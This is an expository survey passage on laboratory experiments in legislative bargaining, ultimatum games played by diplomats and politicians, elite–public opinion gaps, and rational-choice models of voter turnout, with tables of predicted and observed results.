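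The voters' limit of about $5 was an equal fifth of the money and seems to have been a rule of thumb. Fréchette and colleagues also tested an open rule, under which a second member, picked at random, either calls a vote or proposes an amendment. Members who were left out could hope to amend the proposal, so in theory partners should hold out for $6. Students accepted $5 every time. They demanded more than the theory predicts under the closed rule and accepted less under the open rule, as we would expect if they compared their offers with an equal share and did not calculate what refusing was worth.

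Under the open rule, the equilibrium proposer still buys only two votes, so there is an even chance that an excluded member will amend her proposal. Students reduced this risk by including more people. Proposers kept only $6–7, and about a quarter of first proposals failed to pass at once, instead of the predicted half. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) has since reworked the theory and found that delays should be longer and divisions less equal than Baron and Ferejohn thought. If this is right, the students were even further from equilibrium than the original comparison suggested.

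The proposers' caution made more sense in groups of three. In the main experiments of *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003), three students divided $30, which did not shrink if they took longer to agree. Voters rejected almost every offer below a third and many between a third and a half. Given these refusals, a proposer did best by offering her partner 45–50% and keeping slightly more than half, and proposers did roughly that. Like the proposers in the ultimatum game, they responded sensibly to people who did not behave as the theory assumes.

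When a failed vote destroyed half the money, the theory predicted that the proposer's share would rise from 67% to 83%, because a voter who refused could now expect only a sixth. Voters became more willing to accept offers between a third and a half, but they still rejected most offers below a third. Experienced proposers demanded about six percentage points more, a little over a third of the predicted increase.

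The table also includes a later experiment with five members and no cost of delay, from *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005). The observed shares are not strictly comparable, because some are averages of all proposals and others only of those that passed.

| Members | Money left after a failed vote | Proposer's predicted share | Proposer's observed share |
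|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 49–55% |
| 3 | 50% | 83% | 50–59% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% | 39–40% |
| 5 | 80% | 68% | 36–40%, and 48% in the longer experiment |

A simple dislike of inequality does not explain these figures well. In both of the earlier experiments, votes depended almost entirely on the voter's own share. Students who got what they considered enough voted for divisions that left others with nothing. The survey also reports an experiment in which Guillaume Fréchette and Emanuel Vespa varied the cost of delay widely and found that about 90% of votes matched the equilibrium rule of accepting any offer worth at least as much as refusing. But in another experiment, Yves Breitmoser and Jonathan Tan compared the open-ended game with a single vote in which, if the proposal failed, each member received what continuing would have been worth. The two games are the same for people who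 care only about money, but participants played them quite differently.

### Retaliation

Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, reanalysed the data from every majority-rule experiment on the model through 2018. The most common outcome was the smallest possible winning coalition, proposers demanded more than they gave to others, and most first proposals passed. Experience brought behaviour closer to the equilibrium. Baranski and Morton found the predicted effect of the cost of delay on proposers' shares only after 11 to 13 rounds of practice.

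In an earlier version, Baranski and Morton (2020) estimated the formula for the proposer's share directly and reported "little support for the theory". That finding is about the amounts, so it is compatible with the later version's conclusion about the general pattern.

They also found that after a proposal failed, members retaliated against the proposer and those who had voted for her. Suppose that three members are dividing money, delay costs nothing, and a proposal fails. In the stationary equilibrium, where members ignore the past, the failed proposer can still expect a third of the money. If the others will now leave her out of any deal they propose, she gets something only if chance picks her to propose again. She then has a 1/3 chance of keeping 2/3 of the money, so she can expect about 22%. A proposer who expects this has more to lose from a failed vote and may prefer a safer offer.

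The evidence of retaliation comes only from the minority of games in which a first proposal failed, and not every experiment shows it. Fréchette and colleagues found no sign of it in their groups of three, but teams in an experiment by Anthony Bradfield and John Kagel openly discussed retaliating and then did so. Retaliation contradicts the stationary equilibrium but not game theory in general, because some of the model's many other equilibria depend on this kind of punishment.

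### Talk under two voting rules

In these experiments, members could not speak to one another before a proposal. According to the theory, this should not matter. Everyone knows the rules and the amount of money, so members would learn nothing by talking, and their promises are not binding. If a member expects 40 tokens from rejecting a proposal, she might promise to vote for one that gives her 30, but she would have no reason to keep her word.

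Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, tested the theory with students in Los Angeles. Groups of five divided 250 tokens by majority vote and lost a fifth of the money each time a proposal failed. In some sessions, members could send messages to anyone in the group before the proposer made an offer. In equilibrium, the proposer keeps 170 tokens. In the last five games, proposers kept 110 on average without messages and 144 with them. More practice did not have the same effect as messages, since proposers who played 30 games without messages still kept only about 105.

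The messages show how this happened. In 93% of the late conversations, at least one member named a price for their vote, almost always privately. Three people asked one proposer for 50, 40 and 50 tokens. Proposers no longer had to guess what a vote would cost, and members who feared exclusion undercut one another. By the end, fewer than 5% of members argued for fairness in any one game. Andrzej Baranski and John Kagel later found a similar increase in groups of three.

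*Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018) then repeated the experiment, changing only the voting rule so that all five members had to accept. The theory still predicts that the proposer pays 40 tokens for each vote she needs, but she now needs four other votes instead of two, which leaves her 90.

| | Proposer's equilibrium share | Proposer's average share | First proposals that failed |
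|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no messages | 170 | 110 | 13% |
| Majority, messages | 170 | 144 | 15% |
| Unanimity, no messages | 90 | 64 | 44% |
| Unanimity, messages | 90 | 50 | 7% |

The figures come from the last five games, and the average shares from proposals that passed at once. With messages, 94% of those proposals under unanimity gave everyone exactly 50 tokens. Members now wrote mostly to the whole group, and 80% of the conversations about the game included an appeal to fairness. The groups lost about 15% of the money through delay without messages, but only 1% with them. Without messages, delay had become more common with practice, as only 6% of first proposals had failed in the first game.

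Talking moved proposers' shares towards the equilibrium under majority rule and away from it under unanimity, although the students came from the same university and played for the same sums. Neither a strong taste for equal division nor selfish calculation can alone explain both results. A taste for equal division should have appeared under both rules, and selfish proposers who calculated well should have kept nearly 90 tokens under unanimity. The results probably differ because a member who demands an equal share is easy to replace under majority rule but has a veto under unanimity. Camerer and Fehr described the same effect of competition in markets, where the rules determine whose preferences affect the outcome.

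Even under majority rule, where the theory predicted the result well, it was wrong about how the committee got there. Proposers came close to the predicted 170 tokens because members bid against one another, which does not happen in the stationary equilibrium. When people talked under unanimity, the theory did better on efficiency, since it predicts no delay, but worse on the division of the money.

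Requiring unanimity can still do harm when committee members are able to talk. The survey describes a 2020 experiment by Anna Merkel and Christoph Vanberg in which every second of conversation raised the risk that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Groups that needed unanimity talked for longer and broke down more often, especially when some members would get more than others if the group failed to agree.

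### Committees without a fixed proposer

Real negotiators rarely pick one person at random to have the sole right to make an offer. In Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, three people divided 1,000 points on a shared screen. Anyone could suggest a division or agree to someone else's at any moment, and the sum fell by 10% every ten seconds. A deal was final once enough people had kept agreeing to it for five seconds.

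Under majority rule, two people usually agreed to split the money and leave out the third. Under unanimity, agreement took longer. Both results match an earlier experiment with the formal rules. But the proposer's advantage disappeared, and under majority rule the person who suggested the final deal tended to get less than the partner who accepted it. The advantage in the other experiments therefore seems to depend on the proposer being, for a time, the only person who can make an offer. When two people can compete to make a deal with the third, the one who makes the offer may have to give away the larger share.

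Working out whose vote is cheapest can also be hard. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carol take turns, in that order, to propose how to split a dollar, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. If all three proposals fail, Ann gets 60 cents, Ben 30 and Carol 10. In the last round, Carol would buy Ben's vote for just over 30 cents and give Ann nothing. In the second round, therefore, Ann would accept a cent from Ben, and Carol would get nothing. So in the first round Carol will accept a cent from Ann, who keeps the other 99. A member whose vote is expensive in one round is left out of that round's deal, and will therefore accept very little in the round before.

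*Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2019) tested whether students could reason this way. The experiment began with a single vote among three people. If the proposal failed, the proposer and one other member each got 5% of the money and the third got 90%, so it was obvious which partner was weaker. Most successful proposals included just one partner, nearly always the weaker one. Proposers still gave away more than they needed to.

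With two rounds, students at the California Institute of Technology usually still chose the weak partner, while students at the University of California, Irvine, chose the strong one more often. With three rounds, the Irvine students tended to include everybody, and both groups moved towards equal shares among those they included. The students need not have become fairer, since they had exploited a weak partner when they could see who it was. Agranov and colleagues suspect that people who can't predict the votes choose an equal split because it seems safe. Similarly, in the three-round game with hidden sums, limited foresight produced offers that looked generous.

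### How parties share out ministries

Parties that form a coalition government have to divide the ministries. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition partners share the rewards in proportion to the votes each brings, which political scientists call Gamson's law. Suppose that three parties have 45, 45 and 9 seats. Any two of them make a majority, so in the Baron–Ferejohn model they are equally powerful, and whichever one proposes should get two thirds of the rewards. Under Gamson's law, a coalition of 45 and 9 should divide the rewards 83% to 17%, whoever proposes.

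Data on real cabinets have mostly supported Gamson. Paul Warwick and James Druckman weighted ministries by importance and still found that parties' shares were roughly proportional to their seats. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues analysed similar data but measured each party's voting power instead of its seats, and found that the party leading the negotiations did get an advantage.

Fréchette and colleagues gave their groups of three these blocs of votes, with one student in control of each. Once students had some experience, those with nine votes demanded and got about as much as those with 45, which clearly contradicts Gamson's law. Yet when the researchers analysed their data by the method used for real cabinets, comparing each bloc's share of the coalition's votes with its share of the money, they found a positive relationship much like the one the law predicts. The same relationship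 appeared when they simulated players who followed the Baron–Ferejohn equilibrium perfectly.

In this part of the experiment, as in many parliaments, a larger bloc had a greater chance of making the proposal, so large blocs received the proposer's share more often and the small bloc was mostly a junior partner. An analyst who sees only the final division can mistake this for proportional sharing. But the link between votes and money was much weaker than in real governments. For every ten percentage points more of the coalition's votes, a bloc received about three or four points more of the money, while for real parties the figure is close to ten. Fréchette and colleagues think the difference arises because most European parliaments have many parties, which makes seats a better guide to bargaining power there than in a group of three, but their experiment could not test this.

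The 2005 experiment by Fréchette and colleagues casts doubt on whether cabinet data can settle the question. It compared the Baron–Ferejohn rules with a model by Massimo Morelli, in which parties take turns making demands until those of some majority fit within the budget. With five equal members, the first mover should get 60% under the Baron–Ferejohn rules and 33% under Morelli's. Students who moved first got about 40% and 34%. When the researchers analysed the results from each game by the methods used for cabinets, the two looked alike, and both resembled the results from real governments. So we can learn little from the division of ministries about which rules produced it, because people behave much more similarly under the two than the theories predict. Real coalitions also have reasons to share evenly that the students did not, such as the need to govern together for years.

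## Are experienced diplomats and politicians more rational bargainers than students?

Most members of these committees were students dividing a few dollars. Professional negotiators may behave differently. A diplomat has seen many offers and knows roughly what the other side will accept. A politician who bargains badly loses allies and eventually office, so those who last should be the good bargainers. If experience and selection work this way, professional negotiators should come closer to strict economic rationality than students do, and we could learn little about parliaments or treaty talks from the laboratory results.

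Political scientists often generalise from students anyway. Butler and Kousser (2015), in *How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games?*, reviewed 51 articles based on laboratory experiments, published in leading journals between 2002 and 2012. In 37 of them, the participants were college students. Participants interacted with one another in 22 of the articles, and 11 of those drew conclusions about elites, the people who hold the top positions in government and society.

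Some evidence supports the objection. *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (2000) reports that professional lobbyists played closer to game theory's predictions than students did and earned more money. But experience does not always have this effect, since the two studies of chess players in the centipede game came to opposite results.

### The ultimatum game with 102 experienced negotiators

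*The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) reports on an ultimatum game with 102 people who had an average of 21 years' experience in diplomacy, policy or business strategy. Sixty-seven had held senior positions in government, among them former members of the US House of Representatives and officials from the State Department and the Treasury. Another 27 were senior strategists in companies, and eight worked for think tanks and other non-profit organisations.

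The researchers compared them with 132 students at the University of California, San Diego, and with 1,007 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Everyone proposed how to divide a $100 prize and stated a demand. Participants knew they were playing only against members of their own group. The figures below come from the article and its *Supplementary Information Appendix*.

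| | Students | Online workers | Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $39 | $43 | $43 |
| Average demand | $25 | $27 | $31 |
| Patient choices, out of 20 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Level-0 reasoners | 53% | 52% | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoners | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Level-2 reasoners | 7% | 3% | 18% |

Elites offered more than students but no more than the online workers, so only their demands set them apart from both groups. Demands are also a better test of self-interest than offers, because fear of refusal can explain a generous offer but not a high demand. Selfish players who optimise would demand a dollar or less, and elites exceeded this by more than students did.

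### Patient, strategic and still demanding

This result is puzzling because elites were more patient and reasoned further ahead, as the last four rows of the table show. To measure patience, the researchers asked people to choose 20 times between $100 in 30 days and a larger sum in 60 days, with the extra amount ranging from 17 cents to $23. To measure strategic reasoning, they used six versions of the guessing game, with multipliers from 0.25 to 1.75, and assigned each person the level of reasoning that best fitted their guesses.

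Individuals who were more patient or reasoned at a higher level tended to demand less. People demanded about 50 cents less for each additional time they chose to wait. Level-1 reasoners demanded about $6 less than level-0 reasoners, and level-2 reasoners about $10 less. Yet elites demanded $6 more than students on average, although from the shares in the table we would expect them to demand about $2 less because of their reasoning and another $2 less because of their patience. The gap grew to about $11 when the researchers compared elites with students of the same patience and level of reasoning.

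The link between reasoning and demands is clearer among the students and online workers than among the elites. It runs in the same direction among the 91 elites with complete data, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance. Still, nothing in the data suggests that the elites demanded more because they reasoned badly.

LeVeck and colleagues think experience explains the difference. They draw on learning models like that of Gale, Binmore and Samuelson. Proposers who don't know what others will accept play safe and offer about half. People who insist on a high share therefore lose little by it, and others copy them. Selection could have the same effect if people who settle for too little don't rise to senior positions. Either process would move experienced bargainers towards an equal split. Among the elites, people with more years in their field did make higher demands and higher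 offers.

But the effects of experience and age are hard to separate, because the older elites were mostly the more experienced ones. The online workers, who varied in age but had no such careers, offer a partial check. The researchers estimate that a 60-year-old in the elite group demanded about $10 more than a 40-year-old, while the same age difference among online workers added less than $2. This makes it unlikely that people simply demand more as they get older.

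The study by LeVeck and colleagues does not show that experience changed anyone. They questioned each person once, so they cannot separate learning from selection, and they say they cannot call the relationship causal. People who entered government in the 1980s may also have differed from later recruits from the start. The researchers report that the gap between elites and students disappears when they control for age, but nearly all the students were about 20, so that calculation assumes that the trend among middle-aged officials would continue back to college age.

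The money was also too small to matter to these participants. The researchers paid out only one randomly chosen game, so refusing $20 cost a player at most about 20 cents on average. Two-thirds of the elites who reported their income earned at least $200,000 a year. LeVeck and colleagues found no relationship between income and demands after controlling for age, but this was a weak test because so few of the elites were poorer. The low cost of refusing may explain some of the high demands, but it can't easily explain why students and online workers, who risked nearly the same small amount, demanded less.

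LeVeck and colleagues suggest that the same insistence on fair shares has slowed negotiations on climate change. Economists recommend a single worldwide price on emissions as the cheapest solution. Diplomats have rejected it because it would put heavy burdens on developing countries, which have contributed less to past emissions. Poor countries have shown they are willing to refuse agreements that do not share the money for adaptation fairly, although almost any agreement would leave nearly all countries better off than no agreement.

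This parallel is imperfect because a government that rejects a treaty can come back next year and may get better terms, so even a selfish government might refuse. A responder in the ultimatum game can't bargain again. The experiment shows that experienced negotiators will give up money to reject an unfair share even when refusing can't bring them a better offer later. This makes it more plausible that they also reject unfair terms in treaty talks, where they have strategic reasons to refuse as well.

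### Politicians and their parties

Few of the people in that study were serving politicians. For *How Do Politicians Bargain?* (2023), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the ultimatum game to 1,109 serving politicians: 625 local, county and state politicians in the United States, and 484 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Paying them would have been ethically doubtful and in some places illegal, so the money was hypothetical. Each politician read that there were 1,000 euros, dollars or francs to divide, that the money had nothing to do with politics and that the other person would never learn who they were. They then stated how much they would offer and the least they would accept.

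On average, the politicians offered 54% and demanded around 25–30%. They knew whether the other person was a citizen or a fellow politician, and whether that person belonged to or supported their own party or one on the opposite side. The researchers varied both at random. The amounts below are out of 1,000.

| The other person | Average offer | Average demand |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen, own party | 643 | 171 |
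| Citizen, opposing party | 527 | 276 |
| Fellow politician, own party | 505 | 294 |
| Fellow politician, opposing party | 449 | 343 |

Across both kinds of partner, politicians offered 8.5 percentage points more to people from their own side and demanded 7.5 points less from them. The pattern appeared in all five countries and was smallest in the United States, at about six points.

Self-interest can't explain this favouritism. A selfish proposer offers more only to people who would otherwise be more likely to refuse. These politicians demanded less from their own side, so a proposer who knew this and expected the other person to recognise them as a party colleague could safely offer less. If the other person didn't know the proposer's party, as the instructions implied, a selfish proposer had no obvious reason to change the offer. The politicians seem to have cared more about people on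 their own side, or to have thought they owed them more.

Party made a difference of about 11 points with citizens and about five with fellow politicians. Sheffer and colleagues suggest that politicians regularly need votes or support from the other side, so they learn not to treat opposing colleagues too badly. Shared party membership may also be less informative about a colleague, whom a politician can judge in many other ways, than about a citizen, whom it marks as a likely voter. Neither reason applies directly to an imaginary, anonymous division of money. If these explanations are right, the politicians were applying habits from work, much as students in sealed-offer bargaining kept shading their offers when it could only cost them money.

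The halving is uncertain. The difference between the two party effects was close to statistically significant for offers, but not for demands. The researchers also could not rule out explanations that have little to do with politics. For example, a politician may assume that the citizen is poorer than a colleague, or that supporters of the other party are better off.

Politicians offered an average of 60% to citizens and 49% to fellow politicians, while ordinary participants offer 40–43% on average. This doesn't establish that politicians are more generous than other people, because Sheffer and colleagues had no citizens play the same game. They had to compare their results with earlier experiments, which usually involved real money and a stranger about whom the proposer knew nothing. The politicians were dividing imaginary money, so generous offers cost them nothing, and a politician who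 imagines a voter as the recipient has a reason to be generous that students lack. In Cameron's experiment in Indonesia, though, people offered less when the money was imaginary, so we can't assume that real money would have lowered the politicians' offers.

The politicians who took part may also not have been typical. Response rates ranged from 85% in the Walloon Parliament to 10% in the German Bundestag and 1.5% among American state legislators. Results were similar across countries despite these different rates, which is somewhat reassuring.

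### A common fund

Butler and Kousser did give students and politicians the same game. The politicians were 37 American state legislators attending a training course, and the 31 other players came from a Yale laboratory's subject pool. Each player at a table of four or five could take up to 100 points from a common fund. The researchers then doubled what was left and divided it equally. If nobody at a table of five took anything, each got 200 points. A player who took 100 while the others took nothing got 260, so a selfish player would take the maximum. Players earned a dollar per 100 points for a public university of their choice, because the course rules did not allow payments to legislators.

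Over six rounds, legislators took 16 points on average and students 25. The legislators also varied their choices less from round to round. Both groups took more as the rounds went on, which moved them towards the equilibrium, but they remained far from it.

The groups responded differently to changes in the rules. Four minutes of discussion cut the amount that students took from 24 points to 9, in line with many earlier experiments. It cut the amount that legislators took from 16 to 12, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, the researchers reduced the multiplier from 3 to 1.5 and told only some of the players at each table. Legislators who had this private information took about 39 points more than when everyone knew that the multiplier was 3. The amount taken by students in the same position changed much less. A selfish player would take 100 points in every version,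 so the theory predicts no change from either group. The legislators were more cooperative on the whole, but they also took more advantage of information that others lacked.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The course programme had described the session as an exercise in building trust and cooperation. Players sat face to face, and many of the legislators would go on working together. They were also taking money for a university, so a player who took little may have wanted to help all of the universities. Few legislators took much even without discussion, so discussion had little room to change their behaviour. Butler and Kousser present the experiment as a first look at how the groups differ and do not claim that holding office caused the differences.

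### Do elites respond differently to experiments?

Differences in average behaviour may not matter much if researchers mainly want to know what happens when the rules change. Suppose a new voting rule raises cooperation by 20 points among students and 18 among legislators. An experiment on students would then be a good guide to the rule's effect, even if legislators cooperated more to begin with.

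In a 2022 article, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies that had run the same experiment on political elites and on members of the public or students. He compared the effects in 162 cases, covering many political topics. The effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on others in 39 cases. About eight of the 162 differences (5%) would be significant by chance even if the groups never differed. After Kertzer corrected for this, 19 (12%) remained significant.

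Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 leaders and 20,479 members of the American public in surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. When he adjusted for demographic differences, it was between 0.76 and 0.90. Much of the gap therefore came from who becomes a leader rather than from what leaders learn on the job. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), took this to mean that elites argue from the biases of their class. That goes beyond the evidence, because people with similar backgrounds may share knowledge as well as biases.

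Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, reviewed Kertzer's comparisons one by one. They removed 23 that did not test a political effect, such as questions that only checked whether participants had understood the experiment, and combined others that were nearly the same. Of the 90 that remained, 21 (23%) showed a significant difference. They concluded that Kertzer's main result still held.

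Their main reservation was that most of the experiments had hardly affected anyone. Only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on the elites. A newspaper article that changes nobody's mind has the same effect on officials and voters, but that isn't evidence that they think alike. Of the 30 treatments that significantly affected elites, 19 (63%) had a significantly different effect on the public.

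That figure probably exaggerates the difference. Many of the elite samples were small, and small samples can show large effects by chance. Selecting the cases where elites reacted strongly therefore also selects some chance results, which will differ from the results for the public even if the two groups are the same. Guntermann and Lenz thought 30 cases were too few for a strong conclusion. The true share of cases in which the two groups differ may lie anywhere between Kertzer's 12% and their 63%. Researchers could get a better answer by repeating with legislators the experiments that reliably change people's behaviour, such as those that change the voting rule in committee bargaining.

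### What legislators know

Recent work has looked at whether politicians make better judgements, as well as whether they are less selfish. In *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, Zelizer, Kirkland and Dorssom (2025) asked American legislators and a large sample of the public how policy proposals would affect government finances. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased. When the researchers gave them expert estimates, their beliefs became more accurate, and their positions on the proposals came to depend more on cost. The public did about as well on each task.

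By the time legislators voted on bills, however, they seemed to have accurate beliefs about them. Zelizer and colleagues attribute this to the procedures a bill goes through before a vote, not to superior skill. This resembles Simon's idea of procedural rationality, except that the good procedure belongs to the legislature rather than to the individual. It also suggests a weakness in experiments like the ones above, which test politicians alone, without the help they normally have.

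Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, found that American government officials had more accurate beliefs about political facts than the public did. But Democratic and Republican officials disagreed about the facts at least as much as ordinary supporters of the two parties. Their greater knowledge had not removed the influence of party, which also shaped the offers in Sheffer's experiment.

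Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, found another similarity in five experiments. Local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party in power. Willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in closely contested districts and people who saw their opponents as a serious threat.

### What officials think the public wants

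A negotiator also needs correct beliefs about other people, including the voters who will judge the agreement. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared what American foreign policy elites thought the public wanted with what the public said it wanted. It used seven pairs of surveys, conducted between 2004 and 2024, of 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites, who included officials, members of Congress, academics and journalists, consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

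On domestic issues, earlier researchers had mostly found the opposite error, in which politicians assume that voters agree with them more than they do. Kertzer and colleagues explain both errors with a model of how people guess the opinions of a group:

estimate = D × own opinion + (1 − D) × stereotype of the group

D is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the guesser thinks the group is to herself. Suppose support for international cooperation runs from 0 to 100, an official is at 80, and her stereotype of the public is at 30. If she sees the public as very different from herself, with a D of 0.2, she will estimate their support at 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40. If she sees them as much like herself, with a D of 0.9, she will estimate it at 75. When the public is really at 60, the first estimate is 20 points too low and the second is 15 points too high.

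Kertzer and colleagues argue that foreign policy elites tend to see the public as unlike themselves, and so rely mainly on an old stereotype of Americans as inward-looking when they guess what the public thinks. In a further experiment, elites underestimated how much the public would respond to signals from international organisations, and those who held the isolationist stereotype underestimated public approval the most. The elites also judged public opinion less accurately than the public did. An official with such beliefs could turn down an agreement that voters would have supported, even if she was patient, strategic and fair-minded in the negotiations.

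## Can rational choice explain voting and war?

Voting is a problem for game theory because a selfish person who calculated correctly would hardly ever vote in a national election. War is a similar problem because both sides lose lives and money, so two governments that calculated correctly should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Much of the dispute over what political scientists call rational choice theory, which explains behavior by assuming that people pursue their goals as well as they can, has been about these two cases.

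### What one vote is worth

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs asked why anyone bothers to vote. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook developed his answer in 1968, and Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, describe the resulting rule as the starting point for later theories. A citizen votes if

pB + D ≥ C

Here p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is her gain if her candidate wins instead of losing, and C is the time and trouble voting takes. D is any satisfaction she gets from voting, whatever the result. For someone who votes only to influence the outcome, D is zero.

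Suppose that ten million other people vote, and that a voter thinks her candidate's share could be anything from 47% to 53%, with every figure equally likely. That range contains about 600,000 possible vote counts, only one of which is a tie. Her vote would break a tie, but a coin toss would have elected her candidate half the time anyway, so her chance of changing the winner is one in 1.2 million. If voting costs her $10, she should stay at home unless the victory is worth more than $12 million to her.

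Even that chance depends on her being unsure about the race. If she knew that each of the others had an independent 51% chance of voting for the leader, the probability of a tie would have more than 800 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

If nobody else voted, a single vote would decide the election, so someone would have reason to cast one. In equilibrium, just enough people vote to make the chance of deciding the election worth the trouble. In 1983 Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal found equilibria with high turnout even in large electorates, but they assumed that everyone knew how much trouble voting was for everyone else. When they dropped that assumption in 1985, predicted turnout in very large electorates fell to almost nothing. In American presidential elections between 1970 and 2012, about half of the people of voting age voted.

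### Green and Shapiro's charge

The political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made turnout central to their 1994 book *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory*. They argued that rational choice theorists had changed the theory after each failure until it fitted what everyone already knew. In a passage quoted in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, they wrote that the tests that had not failed supported only banal propositions, which "do little more than restate existing knowledge in rational choice terminology".

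If people enjoy voting or think it their duty, D exceeds C in the formula and they vote, but this explanation would fit any level of turnout. A theory with only D also predicts the same turnout in every election, whether or not it is close.

John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina proposed a different change in 1974. Their voters ignore probabilities and avoid the choice they might regret most. Suppose victory is worth $100 to a voter and voting costs her $10. If she stays at home and the others tie, she misses a gain of $40 (half of the $100, minus the $10 cost of voting). If she votes and it makes no difference, she wastes $10. She therefore votes to avoid the larger regret, however unlikely a tie is. But a person who really ignored probabilities would stay at home, because she might be run over on the way to the polling station.

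Defenders of the theory replied that a model can be wrong about how many people vote and still be right about what raises or lowers turnout. Some also argued, though this is harder to test, that the formula had not failed and that theorists had applied it with poor assumptions about what voters know and care about.

### An election in the laboratory

Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, ran elections with students in Los Angeles, using electorates of 3, 9, 27 and 51. They split each electorate into two parties that were either nearly equal in size or had one twice as large as the other. Students could either vote for their own party or abstain. Everyone in the winning party got 105 points and everyone in the losing party got 5, with 55 each for a tie. Each student had a private cost of voting, drawn at random from 0 to 55 points. The instructions never mentioned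 voting and described the cost as a bonus for abstaining. Students played 50 elections so that they could learn.

A vote matters if it turns a defeat into a tie or a tie into a victory, and either change is worth 50 points. In an electorate of 25 against 26, if about 24% of people vote, one vote matters about 26% of the time, so it is worth 13 points. People whose cost of voting is below 13 points should then vote. They make up about 24% of the electorate (13/55), which matches the assumed turnout, so this is the equilibrium. The table compares the equilibrium turnout in each version with the students' actual turnout, which is taken from Merlo and Palfrey.

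| Party sizes | Smaller party, equilibrium | Smaller party, actual | Larger party, equilibrium | Larger party, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 41% | 44% | 37% | 40% |
| 4 and 5 | 46% | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| 9 and 18 | 27% | 38% | 23% | 28% |
| 13 and 14 | 30% | 39% | 30% | 36% |
| 17 and 34 | 21% | 33% | 17% | 27% |
| 25 and 26 | 24% | 39% | 24% | 36% |

The theory predicts that turnout falls as the electorate grows, rises when the parties are evenly matched, and is higher in the smaller party, whose members can less easily leave the voting to others. The students' behaviour showed all three effects, except that turnout in evenly matched elections didn't fall between 27 and 51 voters.

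Levine treats the experiment as a triumph for Nash equilibrium. He compares it with measuring gravity by dropping tennis balls from a window, and stresses that he and Palfrey had no parameters to adjust. As evidence, he cites almost exact predictions of how often elections were close and how often the smaller party won. But those two figures hardly depend on how many people vote. In the electorate split 25 to 26, turnout was more than 50% higher than predicted, yet this lowers the chance that one vote matters only from 26% to 23%. So the theory predicted the closeness of elections well but failed to predict turnout, which was what the paradox was about.

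Quantal response equilibrium, in which people make a mistake more often the less they lose by it, explains the failure well. A student who pays 20 points for a vote worth 11 loses about three cents. Mistakes this small pull turnout towards 50%. In large electorates, where turnout in Nash equilibrium is low, this means too many people vote. With three voters, Nash equilibrium turnout is above half, and Levine and Palfrey found that too few people voted.

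They then used their estimate of the students' precision to predict turnout among hundreds of millions of voters. If the average person values choosing the winner at 100 times the cost of voting, the model predicts about 48%, close to the American figure. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the model assumes that people choose almost at random when so little is at stake. With a precision of 7 and a cost of one hundredth of the value of choosing the winner, even someone whose vote never matters votes with a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.07), or 48%. The model can't explain why turnout in many countries is well above half.

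Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-voter elections with 108 students in Taiwan, who had to state in advance the highest cost they would pay to vote. The smaller party again voted more than the larger, and both voted more when evenly matched. But turnout ranged from 42% to 59%, compared with 37% to 46% in equilibrium. Random mistakes explain only part of the gap. Kuo and Wang fitted the rest by assuming that members of the smaller party get extra pleasure from an upset, which they estimated at about 17 points. They had some evidence for this, because students raised their limits after winning or tying in the smaller party but not in the larger. Still, Green and Shapiro complained about this kind of added assumption.

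### Can the theories be told apart?

Merlo and Palfrey designed a test that a patched theory could fail. They treated the highest cost of voting in Levine and Palfrey's data as unknown and used each of four theories to estimate it from turnout. The true figure was 0.55 times the value of winning.

| Why people vote | Estimated highest cost |
|---|---|
| To influence the result for their own benefit | 0.57 |
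| The same, with some concern for their party's other members | 0.59 |
| The same, with some satisfaction from voting itself | 0.84 |
| To follow the rule that would be best for their party if all its members followed it | 5.90 |

All four theories reproduced the turnout figures almost equally well, so fit alone could not show which was right. But the last theory, ethical voting, overestimated the cost of voting by a factor of more than ten. Because it predicts such high turnout, it can explain the students' abstentions only if voting was very expensive. This mistake would matter in practice. The first three theories imply that paying each voter about an eighth of the value of winning would raise turnout by ten percentage points. Ethical voting implies a payment eleven times as large, which would bring nearly everyone to the polls.

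In this test, concern for others explained voting no better than self-interest did. Merlo and Palfrey estimated that students valued another member's gain at 0.4% of their own, which was not significantly different from zero. But in a party of 26, even a person who valued others' gains at 1% of her own would value a vote only a quarter more than a selfish person would, so the experiment could hardly have detected concern that weak.

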